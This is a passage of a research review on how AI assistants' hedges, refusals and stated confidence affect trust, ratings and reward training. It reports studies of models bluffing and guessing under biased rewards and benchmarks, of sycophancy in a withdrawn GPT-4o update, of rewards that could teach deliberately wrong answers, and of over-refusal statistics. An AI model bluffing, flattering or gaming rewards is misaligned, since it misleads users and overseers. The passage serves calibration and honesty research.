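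Readers may take a hedging word to mean a different probability than the model intended. According to USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots use "likely" to mean 80%, but people take it to mean 65%. An assistant that said "likely" when it was 80% confident would then leave readers 15 points too doubtful, and part of their loss of trust in it would be undeserved.

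### Hedges on every answer

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for learning science and technical subjects. Learners were less likely to adopt its incorrect responses when it always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. The researchers concluded that designers need to make the expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

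They also tested a less wordy chatbot. Learners who used it were better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies, though they didn't turn to other resources more often. By contrast, in the earlier experiment on explanation length, brevity did not clearly help people spot mistakes. A shorter text makes a bad step in an argument easier to find, but this doesn't apply to an answer like "1879", which contains no argument to check.

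The study was quasi-experimental, so the researchers did not fully control who used which chatbot. The groups may have differed from the start, which makes the study weaker evidence of cause and effect than the medical experiment. Its main findings concern errors and learning, and do not show how much learners liked either chatbot.

If a constant hedge only reminds users that the assistant can be wrong, a developer can give that reminder once. *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) describes a classroom experiment with 252 pupils, in which pupils sought more help after a warning that the tutor's on-screen agent might make mistakes. With such a warning in place, the assistant can hedge only when its confidence is low.

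### Feedback, stakes and the chance to check

The experiments also differ in whether participants could find out which answers were right. Kim and colleagues' participants didn't learn this during the task, but they could follow links or search. In the weight-guessing experiment, tentative advisers did better than confident ones only when people learned that the advice was wrong. Answering medical questions with a search engine available falls between that case and no feedback, and the results were also mixed, as trust fell but accuracy rose.

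Participants in the Danish experiment could check the chatbot's answers only against what looked like Google's top result, which was wrong half the time, just like the chatbot. Many took Google's version as the truth and lost trust in the chatbot when the two disagreed. Several also said that the chatbot's early expressions of uncertainty had damaged their trust for the rest of the session. A chatbot that hedged on its wrong answers could have regained some of that trust if participants had received reliable feedback, but without it they had no way to tell well-placed hedges from random ones.

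Stakes might matter too, but none of these comparisons isolates their effect. Kim and colleagues used medical questions but paid participants a flat $5 whether or not they answered correctly, and they caution that people may act differently when asking about their own symptoms. The fire in the TNO video was fictional. Participants in the Danish experiment believed they were earning points for right answers, and some said they wanted a yes or no on topics they didn't care about. Someone checking for a drug interaction before taking a second drug has a much better reason to welcome "I'm not sure" than these participants did.

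The table sets out these differences for the experiments that compared levels or forms of expressed doubt.

| Experiment | Participants | Where the doubt appeared | What participants reported or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 404 | Random half of the answers | Trust, confidence, reliance, accuracy |
| Xu, Song and Lee | 156 | Varied in level between groups | Trust, satisfaction, performance |
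| Danish student experiment | 24 | Blocks of five questions | Trust, confidence, choice of source |
| Kellij and Kerstholt | 606 | Reliability figure or colours | Trust, choice of action |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 192 | Scores for answers, steps or words | Agreement, confidence, checking, accuracy |

Only one of the five studies measured satisfaction, the outcome closest to what preference data record. None of the five placed hedges in answers according to the model's internal confidence.

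### Individual taste for firm answers

People disagree sharply about hedges, which averages don't show. In the Danish interviews, many participants took "maybe" or "I think" as a sign that the chatbot didn't know, and some dismissed an answer as soon as it expressed any doubt. Others trusted the chatbot more when it expressed doubt, which they saw as honest or as a sign that the subject was complex. A few distrusted the most assertive answers, especially when the chatbot didn't justify its confidence.

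People also differ in how often they click on an AI's links. Of the 94 participants who saw impersonal hedges in the medical experiment, 50 never clicked on any, 17 clicked on at least one for every question, and 27 did so for only some questions. Only those 27 could have used the hedges to decide when to click. A hedge could still have prompted the 50 who never clicked to search the web or change their minds, but someone who does neither just gets a less satisfying answer.

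Users' general attitudes to AI also play a part. In the TNO study, people more inclined to trust AI trusted the chatbot more, regardless of what they had learned about its reliability. In the Danish experiment, participants with a more positive view of AI rated the chatbot's integrity higher, and those who used AI more often rated the chatbot as less competent. With 24 participants, these correlations are only suggestive.

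Preference training can produce a nearly uniform style even when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters dislike hedges and choose the plain version 80% of the time, while the other 40% like hedges and choose the plain version only 25% of the time. Overall, the plain version wins 58% of comparisons. Under the amplification formula with $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that began by hedging on 30% of its answers would end up hedging on less than 2%, so the raters who like hedges would almost never see one.

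An assistant that remembers past conversations could instead learn what each user likes, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users over 99 sessions spanning four months, each with preferences about things like tone and how much of its reasoning the assistant shows. The memory systems they tested brought limited gains in choosing the right behaviour, and the one that helped most also applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong. Even with the correct preference available, the assistants had trouble departing from their defaults.

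The benchmark used simulated users, so it can't show whether real people come to like hedges as they learn how well hedges predict errors. Kim and colleagues' participants had only eight questions and about 20 minutes to learn this, and the hedges they saw were random, so there was no relationship to learn. In the earlier trivia game, players had reliable hedges and feedback after every round, and they used the hedges well. A user who looked up a few hedged dates and found several of them wrong would have the same reason to value the next "I'm not sure".

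## Training for honest confidence and its effect on helpfulness scores

Several teams have changed the training reward to favor honest confidence over bluffing, so that hedges better indicate where a model is likely to be wrong. Their models became much less overconfident, usually with little loss of accuracy. It is less clear how much this reduces approval, because most of the methods train the model to state a number, such as "Confidence: 7", and don't train the wording of the answer.

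### The bias towards high scores

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced part of the problem to reward models. They first compared two public preference-trained models with earlier versions that hadn't had that training. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 10. The earlier versions' scores covered much of the scale, while the preference-trained models' scores were mostly near the top.

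The researchers then took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, and appended a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as rewards. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the confidence score, both models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if the answer was bad. When the worse answer had a high score and the better one a low score, the models picked the worse answer far more often than before.

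Leng and colleagues compared high confidence scores with low ones, not with having no score at all, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a reward model rated "I'm confident" below a plain statement. A reward model could penalize any remark about confidence and still penalize "Confidence: 2" more than "Confidence: 9".

### Two repairs to the reward

The first repair retrains the reward model. For each pair, the researchers made four versions, giving both the chosen and the rejected answer a high score and a low one. The new loss is

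$$-\log \sigma(R_{\text{chosen, high}} - R_{\text{chosen, low}}) - \log \sigma(R_{\text{rejected, low}} - R_{\text{rejected, high}})$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is small when high confidence raises the reward of the better answer and lowers the reward of the worse one. A biased model that adds 1 point for high confidence to both has a loss of 0.31 + 1.31, or about 1.63. If it learns to subtract the point from the rejected answer, the loss falls to 0.63. This method needs no new human labels, since it reuses the original choices.

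The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains the reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with a running average $\Delta$ of recent rewards. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0. An answer with a reward of 1 earns 1.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.2 if it states 10%. An answer with a reward of -1 earns -1.8 at 90% and -0.2 at 10%. Confidence therefore works like a bet on whether the answer is better than average.

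But the reward favors extreme stated confidence over accurate confidence. It changes linearly with $s$, so a model does best by stating 100% if it expects to beat the average by any margin, and 0% otherwise. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring -1, the average adjustment is +0.16 for a stated 70% and +0.40 for a stated 100%. The first repair has a similar weakness because its pairs contrast only high and low scores, so they don't teach a model when to state 5 out of 10. Both repairs also count an answer as good if the reward model or the original raters liked it, so a persuasive error can still earn a reward for confidence.

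### What happened to conversational scores

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts and added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They then tested the models on question sets and on two benchmarks that use language models as judges, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10, and Arena-Hard reports a win rate on 500 technical queries. The question-set results given here are for answers without step-by-step reasoning.

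| Model and training | SciQ: calibration error, accuracy | CommonsenseQA: calibration error, accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before RLHF | 0.093, 87.3% | 0.208, 71.8% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Llama, ordinary RLHF | 0.068, 91.1% | 0.173, 76.4% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama, retrained reward model | 0.027, 89.8% | 0.121, 77.1% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| Llama, adjusted reward | 0.032, 90.6% | 0.046, 77.0% | 7.87 | 13.7 |
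| Mistral, before RLHF | 0.095, 88.2% | 0.163, 77.4% | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| Mistral, ordinary RLHF | 0.097, 89.0% | 0.177, 77.5% | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| Mistral, retrained reward model | 0.011, 88.8% | 0.116, 76.3% | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| Mistral, adjusted reward | 0.040, 88.7% | 0.131, 75.9% | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Compared with ordinary RLHF, both repairs lowered calibration error every time and changed accuracy by -1.6 to +0.7 points. MT-Bench scores rose in three of four cases. Arena-Hard scores fell in three of four, by 0.5 to 0.9 points, but these drops are smaller than the standard error, which is roughly 1.5 points for a score near 14% on 500 queries. The repairs therefore had no clear effect on conversational quality, and they kept most of Llama's gains from RLHF.

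But the judges probably saw no expressed doubt in the benchmark answers, because the models had learned to state a confidence score when asked for one, and ordinary benchmark questions don't include that request. The results are good evidence that calibration training needn't damage a model's other skills, but they don't show how judges would have scored the same answers with "Confidence: 4" at the end.

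The repairs also improved confidence less than the calibration error suggests. In the direct answers shown here, discrimination fell in six of the eight comparisons with ordinary RLHF, although the paper reports that the repairs consistently improved it. On SciQ, for instance, Llama's discrimination dropped from 0.65 to 0.61 with the retrained reward model and to 0.59 with the adjusted reward. Some of the gain in calibration may therefore have come from lowering the stated confidence on every answer.

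The same limit appears on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they got only about a tenth of the problems right. After either repair, their calibration error was still around 0.8, so their average confidence was about 90% or more.

Adding the confidence comparisons to DPO worked better. Leng and colleagues continued training a Mistral model that had already been trained with DPO, using a loss that combined the usual preference term with the two terms from the first repair. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error fell from 0.177 to 0.051 and discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.62. On SciQ, discrimination rose from 0.58 to 0.72, but calibration error also rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097. The MT-Bench score barely changed (7.83 to 7.85), while Arena-Hard rose from 13.4 to 15.9. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reached 14.3 on Arena-Hard,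 so some of that gain came from the data.

When the researchers added the confidence prompts but kept the old reward model, Llama scored 7.81 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.00 under ordinary RLHF. They suspect that repeating the same instruction made the training prompts less varied, and found that MT-Bench scores tended to fall as the share of prompts containing it grew. A developer could mistake this drop for an effect of training for honesty, when more varied prompts might avoid it.

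### Why a Brier-score reward makes honesty pay

For questions with checkable answers, a reward can favour the exact probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the usual reward for reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, so the model loses nothing by bluffing. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracts a penalty:

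$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts.

Let $p$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The average of $(q-c)^2$ is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, so the average reward is

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model controls $q$, and the last term is smallest when $q = p$. Any exaggeration or false modesty costs the square of the distance from the truth. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right that the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879:

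| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | -1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | -0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | -0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An honest model earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If it instead gave 1878, which has a 20% chance of being right, it could earn at most 0.04 on average.

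Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the honest answer of 1879 would average -0.21, while an obviously wrong answer such as 1066, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, the highest possible score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods rewarding only calibration could therefore teach a model to give wrong answers deliberately.

Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence would work. The logarithmic score also favours $q = p$, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score here, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would average about -0.19, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. The model would score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving more weight to correctness lowers that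 threshold, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

### Calibration and accuracy under RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also did a separate run on 15,000 maths problems. They did not penalise the model for drifting from its starting version, which is safer here than it would be under a reward biased against hedges.

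| Training | Trained task: accuracy, calibration error | Other tasks: accuracy, calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA run) | 39.7%, 0.53 | 53.3%, 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37 | 53.9%, 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9%, 0.26 | 52.5%, 0.49 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7%, 0.10 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

On the tasks the models trained for, RLCR removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Discrimination on HotpotQA rose from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.69, so the model had learned to do more than state its average accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks it was still poorly calibrated, but much better calibrated than when trained with the correctness reward alone.

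A separate model that predicted whether each answer was right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.07, and left the original answers unchanged. On other tasks, its discrimination was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for RLCR. It also requires running two large models.

The largest drop in accuracy came from an attempt to improve the maths model's explanations of its doubts. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1, then applied RLCR. Calibration improved again, but accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew. The reward was the same as in the other maths run, so the reward alone can't explain the drop.

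RLCR also makes outputs longer, because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a confidence score. On HotpotQA it used 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the model trained on correctness alone. When told to skip the analysis, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis barely helped, and its error was still 0.34. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, and an assistant could keep it without showing readers the analysis.

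Honest confidence scores can also raise accuracy. If the model answers a question many times, a vote weighted by confidence picks the right answer more often than a simple majority vote. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the training approach by adding the confidence a model states about its reasoning to the same correctness and Brier rewards.

All nine evaluation sets that Damani and colleagues list cover question answering or mathematics, and none is a conversational benchmark. Their accuracy figures show that the model still solved problems after training, but don't measure whether it wrote worse emails or whether people would enjoy talking to it.

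### From internal confidence to natural hedges

RLCR compares stated confidence with correctness, not with internal confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train models to state confidence that matches their internal confidence. Their model gives a confidence score after each sentence, and the researchers compare that score with an estimate of the model's internal confidence from repeated samples.

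The main reward is for faithfulness, the match between stated and internal confidence. Other terms reward correct answers, agreement between confidence and correctness, and the required format. Without the reward for correct answers, a model could become less knowledgeable while being perfectly faithful.

The "metacognitive" part rewards the model for judging how faithful it has been. Let $F_{\text{gold}}$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.10 of the internal estimate, and $F_{\text{pred}}$ the model's own guess at that share. Its self-judgment scores

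$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

Training compares 32 answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If an answer's faithfulness reward is above average, the method multiplies that advantage by $1 + Z$, where $Z$ is higher the more accurately the model guesses what share of its sentences are faithful. Suppose 8 of an answer's 10 sentences are faithful. If the model guesses 60%, $Z$ is 0.96 and the advantage grows by a factor of 1.96. If it guesses 20%, the factor is 1.64. Answers with below-average faithfulness don't get this multiplier, so a model can't earn extra reward by correctly predicting that its answers are unfaithful.

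A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then turns the scores into hedges and rewrites the answer to read smoothly. Liu and colleagues keep this step out of the reinforcement learning partly because training tends to make a model repeat the same phrases. Keeping it separate also prevents a reward model that gives low scores to "I'm not sure" from training the hedges away, though users and judges still see them.

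The table gives averages over ten question sets. Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness, accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60, 31% | 0.54, 55% |
| Prompt asking for honest hedges | 0.67, 28% | 0.63, 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged sentences | 0.66, 31% | 0.67, 38% |
| Same rewards without self-judgment | 0.77, 40% | 0.51, 59% |
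| Full method, numerical scores | 0.84, 41% | 0.83, 57% |
| Full method, hedges in prose | 0.82, 41% | 0.83, 57% |

The full method improved faithfulness without losing accuracy, and nearly all of the improvement remained when confidence was expressed in words instead of numbers. GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness when prompted to hedge honestly. Simpler methods can reduce accuracy; fine-tuning on hedged sentences lowered Qwen's by 17 points. Llama's higher accuracy probably comes partly from the reward for correct answers or the preparatory fine-tuning, and isn't evidence that honesty makes a model more knowledgeable.

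Accuracy also depended heavily on the training questions. Liu and colleagues chose 2,000 questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest or lowest. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen's accuracy after training was only 23%, though its faithfulness was still fairly good at 0.76. Including correctness in the reward was evidently not enough to protect accuracy, and a developer who watched only the faithfulness score would have missed the problem. It may be particular to Qwen, since Llama's accuracy was 41% with either selection.

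People then compared the rewritten answers with those of the model fine-tuned on hedged sentences. The new method won 98% of comparisons for diversity, 98% for naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context. People applied these criteria only to the expressions of uncertainty, so the helpfulness result doesn't measure overall satisfaction with the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers were hedged too, but often with the same few phrases and sentence structures. The test shows that people strongly prefer varied, natural hedges to repetitive ones, but not whether they would prefer either to a plain statement. The rewriting model may also write better prose than the smaller fine-tuned model.

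### Training against a simulated listener

Unless an answer states its confidence as a number, readers have to infer it from tone, detail and wording. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) made this inference part of the training reward. One model answers trivia questions, and a second acts as a listener that accepts or rejects each answer. The researchers instructed the listener to ignore its prior knowledge and blanked out the final answer in each response, so that the listener had to judge the delivery.

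Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used the results to build preference pairs for DPO. Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects share the top rank. Right answers that it rejects come next, and wrong answers that it accepts come last. This order penalizes false confidence more than needless doubt, which they acknowledge may not suit every product.

Mistral 7B learned to roughly match its style to its confidence. In a sample of 100 outputs, it hedged or abstained more often on questions it got wrong and gave more detail on those it got right. The researchers then had five people accept or reject answers in a trivia game, leaving out any question whose answer the person already knew.

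| Model | Answers shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79 | 31 | 32 | 6 |
| After training | 78 | 30 | 17 | 7 |

Listeners accepted about half as many wrong answers from the second model as from the first, and almost as many right ones. Their decisions were correct for 52% of the first model's answers and 69% of the second's. But overall acceptance fell from 80% to 60%, so a developer who treated acceptance as approval would have judged the more useful model to be worse. With five annotators and fewer than 80 answers per model, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

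On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method also lowered the model's informativeness score from 0.99 to 0.90, while raising its truthfulness score from 0.27 to 0.55. Training on correctness alone gave 0.97 for informativeness and 0.39 for truthfulness. The share of trivia questions that Mistral declined to answer rose from 1% to 25%, although no training example contained an abstention. It abstained mostly on questions that the original model often got wrong, but people tend to penalize refusals more than cautious wording. The abstention rate changed much less in chat versions of Llama 3. In the 70-billion-parameter version it rose from 2% to 5%, perhaps because that model's earlier training had discouraged needless refusals.

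Confident answers could also be unpleasant to read. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered December, claimed 100% confidence and gave the reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users may find such behaviour annoying, and leave politeness to future work. Their human test recorded whether people accepted an answer, but not whether they liked it.

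### Which studies measured helpfulness

Only the first of these four studies put its trained models through general conversational benchmarks in its main experiments.

| Study | Form of confidence | Nearest measure of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | Number after the answer | MT-Bench and Arena-Hard |
| Damani and colleagues | Number after the answer | Accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | Number per sentence, then hedges | Accuracy, and human choices between styles of hedging |
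| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Wording, tone and detail | Human acceptance, and informativeness |

The study with the best evidence on general helpfulness trained a model to express its confidence as numbers, which the judges probably never saw. The two studies that produced hedged prose didn't test it on open-ended requests.

A developer who wants hedges in the text itself would have to balance the two kinds of reward. Suppose readers take a plain statement to mean 100% confidence and a hedge to mean exactly the model's confidence $p$. Under the Brier penalty, hedging then gains $(1-p)^2$. If a reward model also subtracts 0.20 for the hedge, the gap implied by a 55:45 preference for plain statements, hedging pays only when

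$$(1-p)^2 > 0.20$$

or at a confidence below about 55%. A model that was 70% sure would still bluff. Doubling the weight on the Brier penalty raises the threshold to about 68%, and quadrupling it raises the threshold to about 78%. The developer could therefore buy back well-placed hedges, but each increase would accept a lower preference score on more answers.

That loss would be easy to measure with Liu and colleagues' rewriting step, which adds hedges to a finished answer. Researchers could give judges the same response to an Arena-Hard query with and without the hedges, and so separate the effect of hedging on scores from any change in the model's ability.

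## Evidence from deployed assistants and their benchmarks

A company could test hedging by giving half its users hedged answers and the other half plain ones, then comparing ratings, complaints and how many people came back. No developer seems to have published such an A/B test of hedging or abstention, so the public evidence is indirect. Most of it concerns refusals, which people dislike far more than they seem to dislike hedges.

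### Refusals and disclaimers in Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena votes on single-turn conversations. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest, with 88% accuracy on held-out answers. The labels included refusals, which decline the task, and disclaimers, which state a limitation but still attempt it. Either can be ethical ("I cannot help with that request") or technical, meaning the model lacks the information or ability.

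| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Technical refusals are the closest to abstention, and technical disclaimers are the closest to hedging. In Pasch's example of a disclaimer, the model says it can't predict a football team's lineup for sure but suggests a likely one. After he controlled for the models involved, the length of both answers and their similarity to the prompt, a technical disclaimer lowered the win rate by 9.8 points and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.4. Disclaimers, which still attempt an answer, therefore lowered the win rate about half as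 much as refusals.

If we ignore ties, the overall results for technical disclaimers imply a reward gap of about 0.26, slightly more than the 0.20 in the earlier amplification example. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ on a gap of that size would cut the rate of disclaimers from 30% to about 3%. The gap for technical refusals is about 1.06, four times as large.

These figures are only a rough guide to hedging. A refusal withholds the claim, whereas "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1879" still gives the user a date. Many technical refusals don't express doubt either, since a model may be quite certain that it has no live gold price. Pasch found candidates for hand-labelling by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", so he trained his classifier on few examples of subtler hedges, and it probably counted many of them as ordinary answers. He also didn't check which answers were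 true, so some of the ordinary answers that beat a refusal to state the gold price may have contained an invented price.

Ethical refusals one standard deviation longer than average had a win rate 9 points higher. Extra length made no significant difference for technical refusals, but similarity to the user's prompt raised their win rate by 2.5 points per standard deviation. Users who ask for information the assistant doesn't have, such as a date, may not want a long explanation of why it can't answer.

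*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on safety refusals, also found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. Hedged answers resemble partial compliance because they give the user something to work with. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language-model judges rated ethical refusals much more favorably than voters did, but not technical ones. So replacing voters with these judges wouldn't obviously help an assistant that admits it lacks the information.

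### Wrong answers and refusals in a controlled test

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people prefer a wrong answer to no answer, which Arena votes can't show. In the study, 599 people in the United States saw 18 general questions on topics like health and finance, with prepared answers. One group saw nine true answers and nine false ones. The other groups saw "I'm unable to answer that question" in place of two or four of the answers, with or without a short reason, such as having found conflicting information.

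Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate, so they weren't fooled every time. On average, they rated false answers about 1.6 points higher for satisfaction than refusals on a five-point scale.

| Refusals among the 18 answers | Satisfaction with a bare refusal | Satisfaction with an explained refusal |
|---|---|---|
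| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Explaining refusals helped when they were rare, but had no significant effect when they were twice as common. Average satisfaction over all 18 answers was 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals and 3.21 in the group that saw two explained ones. Replacing two answers rated 3.38 with two refusals rated 1.91 would lower the average to 3.22, so nearly all of the drop came from the refusals' own low ratings.

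The refusals didn't make the remaining answers seem more accurate either. But participants had no reason to think those answers were better, because the researchers rotated refusals across questions and kept half of the remaining answers false. If an assistant refused mainly when it would have been wrong, its other answers would contain fewer errors, and users who checked some of them could notice. Participants in this study didn't choose the questions, and they rated each answer immediately, without learning whether it was true. Their ratings are therefore closer to first reactions than to the opinion a customer would have after a month of use.

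### Whether users carry on after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured users' behaviour rather than their opinions, estimating how much a refusal changed the chance that the user would send another message. Language models pick words with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases in public chat logs. He adjusted for the prompt's content and the level of risk a moderation tool assigned to it, and included only prompts with at least some sign of risk.

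This adjustment matters because people who send risky prompts may leave early whatever the model replies. For one model, Koala 13B, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but after adjustment the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant.

Thirteen combinations of model and user traffic had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 points. The other six showed no clear effect. These are some of the results for OpenAI's models:

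| Model | Traffic | Change in the chance of another message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Extra risky prompts | -17.4 points |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Extra risky prompts | -13.4 points |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | Extra risky prompts | -9.8 points |
| GPT-4o | General | -7.6 points |
| GPT-4o | Extra risky prompts | -2.9 points |
| GPT-4o mini | General | -1.0 points, not significant |

Refusals hurt the same version of GPT-4o more than twice as much with one set of users as with the other, so a company can't estimate the effect of its own refusals from another product's figures. The logs also come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the estimates cover only the next message, so they don't measure subscription cancellations.

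Users don't always send another message because they liked the answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, refusals seemed to increase the chance of another message by 8.2 points, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal for that model repeated or escalated the request. With a factual question, a user who reads "1879" may leave satisfied, while one who reads "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1879" may stay to ask for a source. Counting messages would then favor the hedged answer, though the extra message has little to do with approval.

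Kireyev suggests that the method could also measure the effect of hedging, since a model may hedge in one reply to a prompt and not in another. The method would work worst on an assistant that consistently matched its style to its confidence, because it would nearly always hedge on the same hard questions, leaving few plain answers to compare. The method had this problem with refusals by Llama 2 13B Chat, which refused 68% of the risky prompts, often too predictably for a precise estimate.

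A direct experiment would avoid this. Kireyev explains that companies have trouble running A/B tests of refusals because they would have to answer dangerous requests on purpose, and businesses that rent a model through an interface can't change when it refuses. Both obstacles are weaker for hedges on ordinary facts. A business could have a second model add or remove "I think" before the user sees the reply. The lack of published results may mean only that companies keep them private.

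### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has described how user approval misled it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

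The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

The checks before release mostly looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to confirm this. It released the model based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

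OpenAI reports no test of hedging in either account, so the episode can't show that users dislike doubt. It does show that a developer can reject a style within days even though it won an A/B test. Users could misjudge hedging in a similar way, because a thumbs-up, like a rater's choice, usually comes before anyone has checked the answer.

OpenAI also promised to treat hallucination (stating plausible falsehoods), deception and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results are favourable. It had previously used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. If the company keeps this promise, a model that bluffs could be blocked even though users prefer it, which would give well-placed hedges some protection from approval scores.

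### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Benchmarks, like users, can push models to sound sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary benchmarks teach models to bluff. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so always guessing gives the highest expected score.

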